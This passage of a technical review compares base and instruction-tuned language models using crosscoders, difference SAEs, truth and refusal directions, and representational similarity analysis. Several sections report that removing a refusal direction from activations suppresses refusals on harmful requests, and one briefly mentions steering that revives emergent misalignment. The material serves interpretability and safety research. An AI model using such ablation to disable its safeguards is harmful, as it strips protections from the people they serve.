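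Two latents can give the same reconstruction. A chat-only latent covers tokens A and B, and a base-only latent covers A and C. The penalty on token A is 3 + 3, so the total is still 12, and the dictionary needs one fewer entry. But the label "chat-only" is wrong on token A, where the base model also represents the concept.

In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and some of these were almost never active together. In those cases, both models apparently have the direction, but it is active on different text in each.

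### Latent scaling

To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues tested how much of each model's activity a chat-only latent could explain if its length were free to change. For latent $j$ and a set of target vectors $y_i$ from one of the models, they found the multiplier $\beta$ that gives the best fit:

$$\beta=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{tuned}-y_i\right\|^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,(d_j^{tuned})^\top y_i}{\|d_j^{tuned}\|^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

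In latent scaling, the ratio $\nu=\beta^{base}/\beta^{tuned}$ is near 0 if the latent explains nothing in the base model and near 1 if it explains as much there as in the tuned model.

They calculated the ratio for two targets. The first is the error that remains when the crosscoder reconstructs an activation without latent $j$, which gives the error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$. In the shrinkage example, this error contains the concept with strength 2 in the base model and 5 in the tuned model, so the error ratio is 0.4. The second is the crosscoder's full reconstruction, which gives the reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$. The reconstruction ratio is needed for decoupling because the base-only latent already accounts for the concept in the base model, leaving nothing in the error. If tokens A and B are equally common, the base model's reconstruction contains the concept on half of the tokens where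 the chat-only latent is active, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.5.

Minder and colleagues treated a latent as truly chat-specific only if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Both invented latents fail this test, as did most of the chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder. Many of those chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, and some had error ratios of about 0.5.

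### What remained after the change to BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. For each batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK scores every activation by $f_j(\|d_j^{base}\|+\|d_j^{tuned}\|)$, keeps the $n\times k$ highest and sets the rest to zero. They chose $k=100$, so an average of 100 latents were active per token.

This changes both examples. A base vector of strength 2 now removes an error of 4 without a penalty. The version with two latents is now at a disadvantage because it uses two of the limited places on token A, while a shared latent would use one.

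| Latents in the Gemma 2 2B crosscoders | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only ($\Delta_{norm}$ up to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only (0.9 or more) | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 chat-only latents passed the latent scaling test. But 134 is a poor estimate of how many concepts are specific to the tuned model, because it depends on the cut-off of 0.9. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_{norm}$ to the 3,176 latents from the L1 crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they set for the two ratios. They found the same difference in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

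Many of the chat-only latents clearly relate to an assistant's work. One is active on questions about the model's own feelings and experiences, and another when the user states something false. A third is active on requests for information the model doesn't have, such as the current price of gold, but not on a question about what determines that price. Other latents track how long or detailed an answer the user wants.

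Several latents relate to refusal, and they activate on different kinds of input. One is strongly active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the opposite. Minder and colleagues added each latent's vector to the tuned model's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" With the first, the model wrote that it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the second, at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then discussed making cheese, so these latents can start a refusal but don't necessarily sustain it.

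### Moving the difference into base activations

Interpretable latents may still have little to do with how the models' answers differ. To test this, Minder and colleagues ran the tuned model on 512 conversations in which it had written the replies, but replaced its middle-layer activations with the base model's. The remaining layers were still those of the tuned model. They measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the tuned model's normal ones with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions:

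$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p$ comes from the altered run and $q$ from the normal one. They then added the chosen latents' tuned-model vectors to the base activation, each scaled by its latent's strength, and measured how much the divergence fell. To test all the latents together, they replaced the base model's reconstruction with the tuned model's but kept the base model's reconstruction error.

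Using all latents, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by 59 percent over whole replies and by 78 percent over tokens 2 to 10, the first nine scored. With unmodified base activations, the average divergence was more than three times as high over these early tokens as over whole replies.

To find which latents account for the change, Minder and colleagues also ranked the 3,176 selected BatchTopK latents by $\Delta_{norm}$ and tested each half. On the first nine tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50 percent and the bottom half by 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half, so the decoder-norm measure had failed to find the latents that mattered. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead gave results close to those of BatchTopK.

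Minder and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding the tuned model's reconstruction error. Over whole replies, this reduced the divergence slightly more than the tuned model's reconstruction did. A researcher who reads only the crosscoders' latents would therefore miss much of what makes the tuned model's later tokens different. The percentages also cover only the difference that has built up by the middle layer, because every run used the tuned model's later layers.

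### Template tokens

About 40 percent of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens of the chat template. Of all the chat-only latents, 67 percent had at least a third of their activations on these tokens.

Minder and colleagues tested how much these positions matter by giving the later layers the tuned model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This did as well as or slightly better than adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. To keep the comparison fair, they excluded the first token of the reply. The tuned model predicts that token from a template token, so the prediction would have been almost perfect by construction.

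The result suggests that the tuned model collects information about the conversation at the template tokens and uses it to shape its reply. Some latents encode specific information there. The latent for requested detail has 93 percent of its activations on template tokens, but it activates strongly when the user requests a detailed cake recipe and not at all when the user requests a one-sentence recipe.

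But the comparison is least fair at template tokens, which are almost new to the base model. A latent can look chat-specific because the base model doesn't recognise the marker as the end of a question, even if that model would represent the question's content after an ordinary line break. In an independent crosscoder for the same two models, trained without Gemma's official template, 1.6 percent of latents (265 of 16,384) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 percent in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. The missing template may explain part of that gap, though the smaller dictionary could too. A cleaner test would be to give both models the same conversations with plain-text speaker labels and check which of the 134 latents are still chat-specific.

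### SAEs trained on activation differences

Members of the same group later found a simpler method that captured more of the difference in behaviour. They trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the tuned activation minus the base activation at each token. In the replacement test, the difference SAE's reconstruction recovered 88 percent of the KL gap, compared with 60 percent for the crosscoder's. Its reconstruction error recovered 30 percent, compared with 60 percent for the crosscoder's error. The two figures for each method need not add up to 100 percent because the later layers respond nonlinearly to changes in the activation.

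The difference SAE probably does better because it doesn't have to represent anything that subtraction cancels out, while a crosscoder has to use most of its dictionary on what the two models have in common. The advantage remained when the experimenters cut the dictionary to 2,304 latents, which still recovered 82 percent of the gap, so it doesn't come simply from having more latents. Among latents that latent scaling marked as strongly chat-specific, those from the difference SAE also recovered more of the gap than those from the crosscoder or from an SAE trained only on the tuned model.

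In a separate two-week project on the same Gemma pair, researchers built a hybrid with the base model's layers up to the middle and the tuned model's layers after that. Given a greeting that ended "I'm here to help with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42 percent of 1,000 samples. Adding one latent from a difference SAE reduced that to 2 percent. Post-training can evidently suppress phrases as well as add them, and a search for new concepts could easily overlook the suppression.

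Subtraction hides how strongly each model represents a concept. If a concept has strength 2 in the base model and 5 in the tuned model, the difference is 3. It is also 3 if the concept is absent from the base model and has strength 3 in the tuned model. Researchers need the original activations to tell these cases apart. Difference SAEs are better for predicting how post-training changes the output, but they give less information about what the base model already represented.

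### Reserving latents for each model

BatchTopK reduces the artefacts of the L1 penalty, but crosscoders still favour shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, while a chat-only latent would reduce the chat model's error by 1.0. The dictionary would include the shared latent because it reduces the total error by 1.2. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed their tests did not increase.

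The competition also affects what the remaining latents represent. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared Claude-like models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* and found that latents belonging to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of them responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the high activity in synthetic data when the dictionary was too small. A latent that helps only one model has to be useful on many tokens to get a place in the dictionary, so it tends to combine several concepts. To address this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared, with identical vectors in both models and a much lower penalty. These latents captured much of the activity common to both models, and the model-specific latents became easier to interpret.

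*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) goes further by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and fixing the other model's vectors there at zero. In a test on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 belonged to only one model. The new design recovered more of those 102 than the standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. That may be acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one. However, the design rules out the decoder-norm test, because a base vector fixed at zero is not evidence that the base model lacks the concept.

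As a separate check on real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's vector. They steered each model with its version of the vector and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. If the effects differed, they counted the latent as exclusive to one model. They compared the tuned Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, so their findings concern differences between two developers' models, but the same check would also work on a base model and its tuned version.

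Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine reserved latents with the idea of modelling the difference directly. They set aside 20 percent of the dictionary for shared latents and add a term to the loss that only the remaining latents, $N$, can reduce:

$$\left\|(h^{tuned}-h^{base})-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,(d_j^{tuned}-d_j^{base})\right\|^2$$

They searched ten narrowly fine-tuned models for a latent that matched the training and changed the model's behaviour when they steered with it. They found one in each of the ten. The method with designated shared latents succeeded for six. They report four for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, although their description of one version lists five.

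A loss that rewards differences between models might also produce spurious ones, so Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They measured one copy's share of the combined length of each latent's two vectors, which would be 0.5 for a fully shared latent. The share stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent appeared specific to either copy. The Gemma experiments lacked this useful control. But it doesn't test how much the method's findings vary across seeds when the models do differ, and Kassem and colleagues studied narrow fine-tuning, not the full step from base model to assistant.

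### New features and old features in new contexts

Minder and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish a feature that post-training created from an existing one that became active on different inputs (feature drift), because both models share a single activation strength for each latent. Suppose the base model uses a direction for declining a request only when reading fiction, while the tuned model uses the same direction after a harmful question. A chat-only latent could represent the tuned model's use of it. Latent scaling is computed only on tokens where this latent is active, and the base model does not use the direction on those tokens. Both ratios are therefore zero, as they would be for a new direction, so the label "chat-specific" covers both new features and feature drift.

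The vectors also give some evidence. The L1 crosscoder has pairs of nearly parallel latents that are active in different contexts, and these look like feature drift. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent with a cosine above 0.9 to any latent whose base vector was at least 80 percent as long as its tuned one. That slightly favours the view that the 134 latents represent new directions. But the dictionary may lack a latent for the base model's use of a direction, particularly if that use is rare, and the 0.9 threshold would exclude a pair with a cosine of 0.85.

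Steering doesn't settle the question either. Kassem and colleagues added their latents' vectors to the models from before the narrow fine-tuning, and several began to show the fine-tuned behaviour. For emergent misalignment, they conclude that the capability was already present but inactive. But they also tested a model fine-tuned on a false claim about baking cakes at 450°F. The original model rejected the claim, but accepted it when they added the vector. The original model probably had no feature for this invented fact. More likely, the vector supplied content that the later layers could use, so its effect is not evidence that the original model ever produced that content itself.

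A more direct test would be to run the base model on a large sample of pretraining text and find the passages where its activations project most strongly onto a chat-only latent's tuned vector. If those passages shared a clear theme, such as characters declining requests, the base model probably already used that direction and chat tuning repurposed it. If they had nothing in common, and random directions gave similar results, the case for a new feature would be stronger.

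## Directions for truth and refusal

A researcher can compute a direction for refusal or truth directly from a model's activations on labelled prompts, without having to find it among a crosscoder's tens of thousands of latents. Du and colleagues computed both directions in the same matched pairs of base and tuned models. The truth direction was nearly the same in the base and tuned models, while the refusal direction was very different.

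### What a difference of means contains

Both directions are differences of means, like the truth direction in the toy model. For a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, the refusal direction is

$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{s\in H}h(s)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s\in B}h(s)$$

where $h(s)$ is the activation for request $s$ at a chosen layer and token.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first for how dangerous the topic is and the second for how strongly the model tends to refuse. In the base model, two harmful requests give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two harmless requests give (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The refusal direction is the harmful average minus the harmless average, (4, 1). In the tuned model, the harmless requests give the same activations, but the harmful ones give (3, 4) and (5, 6), which average (4, 5). The refusal direction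 is now (3, 4).

The cosine between the two directions is 0.78, even though both models represent danger and declining along the same two axes. Tuning changed only how far harmful requests move the activation along each axis. The direction a researcher would call the base model's refusal direction is mostly a danger direction, because the method returns everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts.

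Real refusal directions also depend on which requests are contrasted to compute them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reference direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. Directions computed from other data with the same contrast had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the reference. Contrasting refused with answered harmful requests gave 0.68, but contrasting refused with answered harmless requests gave only 0.39. Refusals of harmless requests therefore seem to follow a partly different direction.

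### Factual knowledge and truth

Du and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. For each, they compared the base model with the developer's tuned version and a version that had received only supervised fine-tuning on Tulu, a public instruction dataset.

They first looked for where the models store facts. They took pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", ran the model on both, and copied the activation at one layer and token from the true statement into the run on the false one. If the model then classified the false statement as true, that position held relevant information. They repeated this for every layer and token to map these positions.

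In both the base and tuned models, the important positions were the subject, the object and the last token. The maps for Llama's base and tuned versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Mistral gave similar results, except on one dataset where the supervised version called most false statements true. These correlations are slightly inflated because the experimenters set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, which makes all positions that mattered little in both models match exactly. Individual positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

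Du and colleagues also copied activations between the two models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts and has also developed new ones. They suggest that corrections to a base model's factual knowledge should carry over to its tuned version. This is plausible, although copying activations differs from editing a fact in the weights.

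For the truth direction, the experimenters used six datasets of simple statements and took the activation at the last token of each statement. The directions from the base and tuned versions of Llama had high cosine similarities. They then used each direction to classify statements as true or false and to change the model's verdict. The table gives the results in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each row, they computed the direction from the other five datasets. An intervention effect of 0 means no change in the verdict, and 1 means a complete reversal.

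| Statements | Accuracy, tuned direction | Accuracy, base direction | Intervention effect, tuned direction | Intervention effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
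| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction classified statements more accurately on three datasets and had the larger intervention effect on five. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a direction can tilt quite far and still separate two well-spaced groups. The interventions are more convincing, and the base direction still did about as well as the tuned one when the experimenters tried ten different strengths for each. Results were similar for Mistral's tuned version. These tests used only short, unambiguous statements that the model hadn't written, so a tuned model could keep this direction and still represent the truth of its own replies differently.

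### Transfer of the refusal direction

Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and tested them on 100 of each. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from both tuned versions.

They then removed each direction while the model responded to harmful requests, and added it while the model responded to harmless ones. The table shows the share of requests the model refused.

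| Llama-3.1-8B version | Direction from | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Supervised only | no intervention | 99% | 1% |
| Supervised only | Supervised only | 79% | 100% |
| Supervised only | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | no intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
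| Instruct | Supervised only | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model in either test. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction is of limited use in tuned models.

Adding the base direction to the supervised Tulu version, however, made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests despite the very low cosine, which shows how poorly a cosine can predict a direction's effect. Du and colleagues suggest that this version refuses more readily and that preference training later reduced the tendency in Instruct. But the Tulu version is not an earlier stage of Instruct. A separate project trained it from the same base model on other data, so the data could explain the difference just as well.

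The low cosine may come partly from how the experimenters chose the directions. They searched over layers and tokens for the most effective direction in each model. The three Llama directions came from the same layer but from different token positions, and the base model's prompt used a different template. The comparison therefore changes the weights, the template and the position at once. The truth directions all came from the last token of the statement, so their position did not vary.

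Results from two other pairs suggest that position isn't the whole explanation. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the base and tuned directions came from the same layer and position. Tuned Qwen refused 68 percent of harmless requests when its own direction was added and 27 percent when the base direction was added. For Gemma, the figures were 75 and 9 percent.

The length of the vector could also matter. In the two-dimensional example, adding the base direction (4, 1) moves an activation one unit towards declining, and adding the tuned direction (3, 4) moves it four. A base direction that seems ineffective may only need to be added at a greater strength. Du and colleagues tried a range of strengths for truth but describe no such range for refusal. But length cannot explain the failed removal in Instruct, because removal depends only on where a direction points.

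The refusal direction also depends on how a model was tuned, so there is no single "tuned" direction to compare with the base model's. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tuned each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, in three ways. They trained one version to imitate safe answers, one to reason about a request before answering, and one to prefer good answers over bad ones. In all three families, each kind of training produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other two. The imitation and preference directions were closer to each other than to the reasoning direction. In Gemma's late layers, for instance, the cosine between the imitation and preference directions fell gradually from 0.8 to 0.72.

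Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training objective because they matched the data, but the match was only partial. The imitation and reasoning models learned from 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless, while the preference models learned from 11,179 prompts drawn from a safety dataset. The imitation and preference directions were still the closest pair, which is more striking given this difference in data. Perhaps the reasoning models differ because they start a reply by assessing the request, so the decision to refuse comes later.

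### Refusal in base models

The base Llama in Du's experiment refused 21 percent of harmful requests without any intervention. This makes it harder to attribute the low transfer to base models having no refusal mechanism at all. Many researchers assumed that they had none, and Galichin and colleagues still describe refusal as absent in base models.

In September 2024, a group of interpretability researchers found higher refusal rates in base models. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48 percent of 100 harmful requests, while their chat versions refused 90 percent. The researchers warn against taking the exact rates too seriously, since small edits to the prompt can change a base model's answers a lot.

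They also computed refusal directions from both the base and chat models in each pair and applied them to the base model. Adding either direction raised the base model's refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 percent. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the refusal direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. They concluded that chat tuning strengthens a mechanism these two base models already have.

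Du and colleagues found poor transfer from base to tuned in these same two pairs. Both results can be right, because a shared mechanism is compatible with a low cosine between the two averages. In the two-dimensional example, the tuned direction contains a large step towards declining, which could work in either model, whereas the base direction contains a small step mixed with a lot of "danger". The 2024 group also adjusted the strength of the vector they added, which would compensate for a short base direction.

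The base models may refuse because their training data contains chatbot text. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and its refusals began spreading across the web. Many of their refusals read like a chat model's. But LLaMA 1, which the group included as a check because its web data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests.

But LLaMA 1 refused differently. Its answers were often short and blunt, and adding its own refusal direction often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand the request or not to be able to help. Removing the refusal direction did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing, though removing Vicuna's own direction worked on Vicuna, its chat version. A base model can evidently refuse without chatbot transcripts in its training data, but those transcripts may be why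 newer base models refuse in the style, and along the direction, of their tuned versions. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of its older data.

Filtering pretraining data could also make refusals more common without adding any. Gemma 2's developers removed pretraining text to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Suppose 100 passages contain a harmful request, and the other person complies in 80 of them and declines in 20. If a filter removes 60 of the 80 passages where the person complies, the share of refusals rises from 20 to 50 percent, and a model trained to predict the remaining text will learn the new proportion.

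Training on ordinary writing may be enough to make a model refuse some requests. People online often say that they can't help because they don't know how, and a text in which an "assistant" receives a criminal request could plausibly continue with a refusal. In an informal check, Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of the refusals were incompetent. The weights were the same in both cases, so the refusal rate depends heavily on which character the prompt leads the model to predict.

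### Instruction data in pretraining

Some developers put instruction data into pretraining itself, which is the most serious complication for comparing base and tuned models. The "Qwen2 Technical Report" describes mixing "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining and using earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. The developers have said less about Qwen 1.5, the model used in the refusal experiments. The 2024 group added this uncertainty to its list of limitations after a reader pointed it out.

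Newer Qwen models fit the same pattern. SAEs transfer unusually easily within the Qwen2.5 pairs. Nguyen and colleagues tested their three base models on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Base Qwen3-8B refused 17.2 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 percent for Gemma-2-9B. On a set of harmful prompts, a classifier judged 33.3 percent of Qwen's answers harmful, compared with 65.5 percent of Llama's and 72.1 percent of Gemma's. We would expect these figures if Qwen had seen many more assistant-style answers, but they don't identify the cause. A base model can also have a low rate of harmful answers because it writes nonsense.

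The label "base" therefore refers to the stage at which a developer released the weights, and a base model may already have seen instructions. If it has learned from many assistant replies, comparing it with its tuned version measures the effect of additional instruction training. A small difference could then mean that post-training changes little, or that much of the change happened earlier. Researchers who need a model without modern chatbot data can use an older one such as Pythia or LLaMA 1, though these models are less capable.

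Checkpoints saved during pretraining help show when a direction appears. In an exploratory experiment on the open model OLMo, researchers computed directions for harmful content at many points in training and used them to steer the final instruct model. Directions from late in pretraining had the expected effects, but only modestly, while those from any stage of post-training worked much better. This suggests that pretraining had already produced part of what the instruct model uses, and that post-training either strengthened or reorganised it.

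### Refusal in a base model's dictionary

If tuning reuses features from the base model, a base SAE should contain the parts of the tuned model's refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues tested this in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the SAE they had trained on web text for their six-pair test. They ran it on the tuned model and picked the 64 latents whose activation increased most from harmless to harmful requests. They then approximated the tuned model's refusal direction as closely as possible with a positively weighted sum of these latents' decoder vectors. For comparison, they picked another 64 latents by running the same SAE on the base model.

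| Number of latents | Cosine, chosen on the base model | Cosine, chosen on the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only five latents appeared in both sets of 64. Galichin and colleagues interpret this as feature drift, meaning that after tuning, harmful requests activate existing features that they did not activate before.

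A cosine of 0.51 means that the mixture captures only 26 percent of the direction's squared length, since that share is the square of the cosine. For the latents chosen on the base model, the share is 12 percent. Sampling noise cannot account for the rest, because in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, refusal directions computed from small random subsets of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.96 with a fixed reference.

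It is also unclear how much of the 0.51 reflects the meaning of the latents. If this SAE's 65,536 latents were random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the 64 best aligned with any given target would each have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it, but their sum would have a cosine of about 0.5. Galichin and colleagues chose latents by their strength rather than their alignment with the target, so chance cannot have contributed that much. But the two criteria overlap, because a latent that becomes stronger on harmful requests tends to point towards the average activation on those requests. Only the latents chosen on the tuned model had this advantage, since the target came from the same activations. A fair baseline would apply the same selection to an unrelated contrast, such as formal and informal requests, and test how closely those latents match the refusal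 direction.

The interventions are better evidence of reuse than the cosine. When Galichin and colleagues removed the 64-latent mixture chosen on the tuned model, this suppressed refusal about as well as removing the full direction. Adding the mixture caused refusals on about half of the harmless requests. The mixture chosen on the base model had a much weaker effect when removed and almost none when added. Removing a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is 0.51 would, through that overlap alone, take only about a quarter of that direction out of an activation, so some of the mixture's other components probably contribute to refusal too. This would fit with refusal depending on several features, as the separate crosscoder latents for different kinds of harmful request also suggest.

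The claim that these features were inactive in the base model is less secure, because Galichin and colleagues gave that model bare instructions that did not indicate an assistant would answer. The base models that refused so often in 2024 were given prompts that labeled the two speakers. With such labels, the base Gemma might have activated more of the same latents, and the overlap might have been larger than five out of 64.

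The missing three quarters of the direction could be new, or the dictionary could lack latents for something the base model does represent. An earlier result by Kissane and two colleagues, which Galichin and colleagues cite, favours the second possibility: an SAE trained on a base model could approximate the refusal direction if its training text focused on chat. An SAE trained on web pages, which rarely contain refusals, is unlikely to learn latents for them. Refusal can therefore look like an old feature or a new one depending on the SAE's training text, even when the base model is the same.

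The cosine of 0.51 therefore supports only the claim that directions from the base model's dictionary contribute to refusal in the tuned model, and is weak evidence that post-training added nothing. A more informative experiment would train two SAEs on the base Gemma, one with web text and one with conversations, and try to rebuild the same refusal direction from each. If the conversational dictionary raised the cosine to near 1 but still rebuilt random directions poorly, most of the refusal direction would have been available before post-training. If the cosine stayed near 0.51, it would be more plausible that post-training added a new direction.

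## Number and emotion geometry in matched model pairs

Truth and refusal are each represented by a single direction, whereas numbers and emotions are families of concepts whose arrangement also matters. In a model's activations, 9 may be closer to 10 than to 100, and grief closer to gloom than to joy. Researchers can compare these arrangements between a base model and its tuned version even if tuning has moved every individual direction.

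### Representational similarity analysis

The usual tool is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares tables of distances. A researcher runs a model on a set of items, records one activation per item and measures the distance between every pair. The researcher then ranks the pairs from closest to furthest and correlates these ranks with those in a second table, which can come from another model or from a theory. If there are no ties, this rank correlation (Spearman's) is

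$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same in both tables and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Suppose a model gives these distances for the numbers 1, 10 and 50:

| Pair | Plain difference | Difference in logarithms (base 10) | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
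| 10 and 50 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 50 | 49 | 1.70 | 0.45 |

The model's distances have the same order as the logarithmic distances, so their rank correlation is 1. The first two pairs swap ranks when the model's distances are compared with the plain differences, which gives a correlation of 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The wrong theory still scores well above zero, so a researcher has to compare rival theories and not just report that one fits.

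An RSA score, like the SVCCA score for matched SAE latents, doesn't change if all of a model's activations rotate together, so a high score is no evidence that a direction taken from one model would work in the other.

### Numbers in base and tuned Llama-3-8B

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) used RSA to test whether models space numbers evenly or logarithmically. Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five short sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged the activations for each number. In tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, logarithmic spacing fitted the distances better than even spacing at every layer in the second half of the network. This would be consistent with the geometry coming from corpus statistics, since small numbers are much more common than large ones in web text.

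The only base model in the study was Llama-3-8B. Its distances correlated with the logarithmic table at 0.95, compared with 0.94 for the tuned version. These figures compare each model with a theory, not the two models with each other. If two tables correlate with a third at 0.95 and 0.94, their correlation with each other is at least

$$0.95\times0.94-\sqrt{(1-0.95^2)(1-0.94^2)}\approx0.79$$

Tuning could therefore have rearranged the numbers noticeably while keeping the overall logarithmic pattern. Correlating the two models' tables directly would settle this.

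In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) then looked for a jump in distance where numbers gain a digit. The test at 10 used the numbers from 4 to 20 and compared two theoretical distance tables. One contained only logarithmic differences, and the other added 1 to every pair on opposite sides of 10. With natural logarithms, the distance between 9 and 10 rises from 0.11 to 1.11 in the second table, while the distance between 8 and 9 stays at 0.12. The results below are the average gain in correlation from adding the boundary.

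| Boundary | Base Llama-3-8B | Tuned Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (one digit to two) | +0.032 | +0.023 |
| 100 (two digits to three) | +0.305 | +0.319 |
| 150 (no new digit) | +0.016 | +0.017 |
| Cold to hot temperatures | −0.069 | −0.062 |

The jump appears in the same places in both models. It is probably caused by the way people write numbers. Llama's vocabulary has a single token for 9 and a single token for 10, so the number of tokens can't explain the jump, but the two numbers still differ in length and in the contexts where they appear. Little in instruction tuning would change how a model represents strings of digits, so finding the jump in both models is weak evidence about concepts that tuning targets directly, such as refusal. Both studies also come from the same author and use the same matched pair, so they are not independent confirmation.

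### Chance performance and the choice of prompt

The first study also tested whether the models could pick the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Tuned Llama answered 78.5 percent correctly and base Llama 50 percent, which is chance. Cacioli concludes that pretraining creates the geometry and instruction tuning lets the model use it.

The base model's failure could also come from the prompt. With the prompt format Cacioli originally planned, tuned models scored 50 percent too, because they favoured one answer position. Their scores rose only after Cacioli labelled the options A and B and added the chat template. Tuned Mistral also scored 50 percent in one test on plain digits, such as 47 against 83, but both Llama and Mistral scored at least 97 percent on digit comparisons in another part of the same study. In the later study of digit boundaries, tuned Mistral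 scored at least 99.9 percent. A score of 50 percent is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot compare numbers.

A preference for one position can completely hide a weak ability. Suppose a model always adds 2 to the log-odds of answer A and 0.5 to the log-odds of the larger number. The log-odds of A over B are 2.5 when A is larger and 1.5 when B is larger. The model answers A both times and scores 50 percent, even though its log-odds depend on which number is larger.

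Base Llama's output contains a trace of number information. Its log-odds for the two answers differed by an average of 0.075 when the numbers were on opposite sides of a digit boundary and 0.061 when they were on the same side. For tuned Llama, the averages were 8.39 and 7.77. But this measure doesn't show which answer the model preferred, so the base model's result may reflect a change in the digits rather than a comparison of the numbers.

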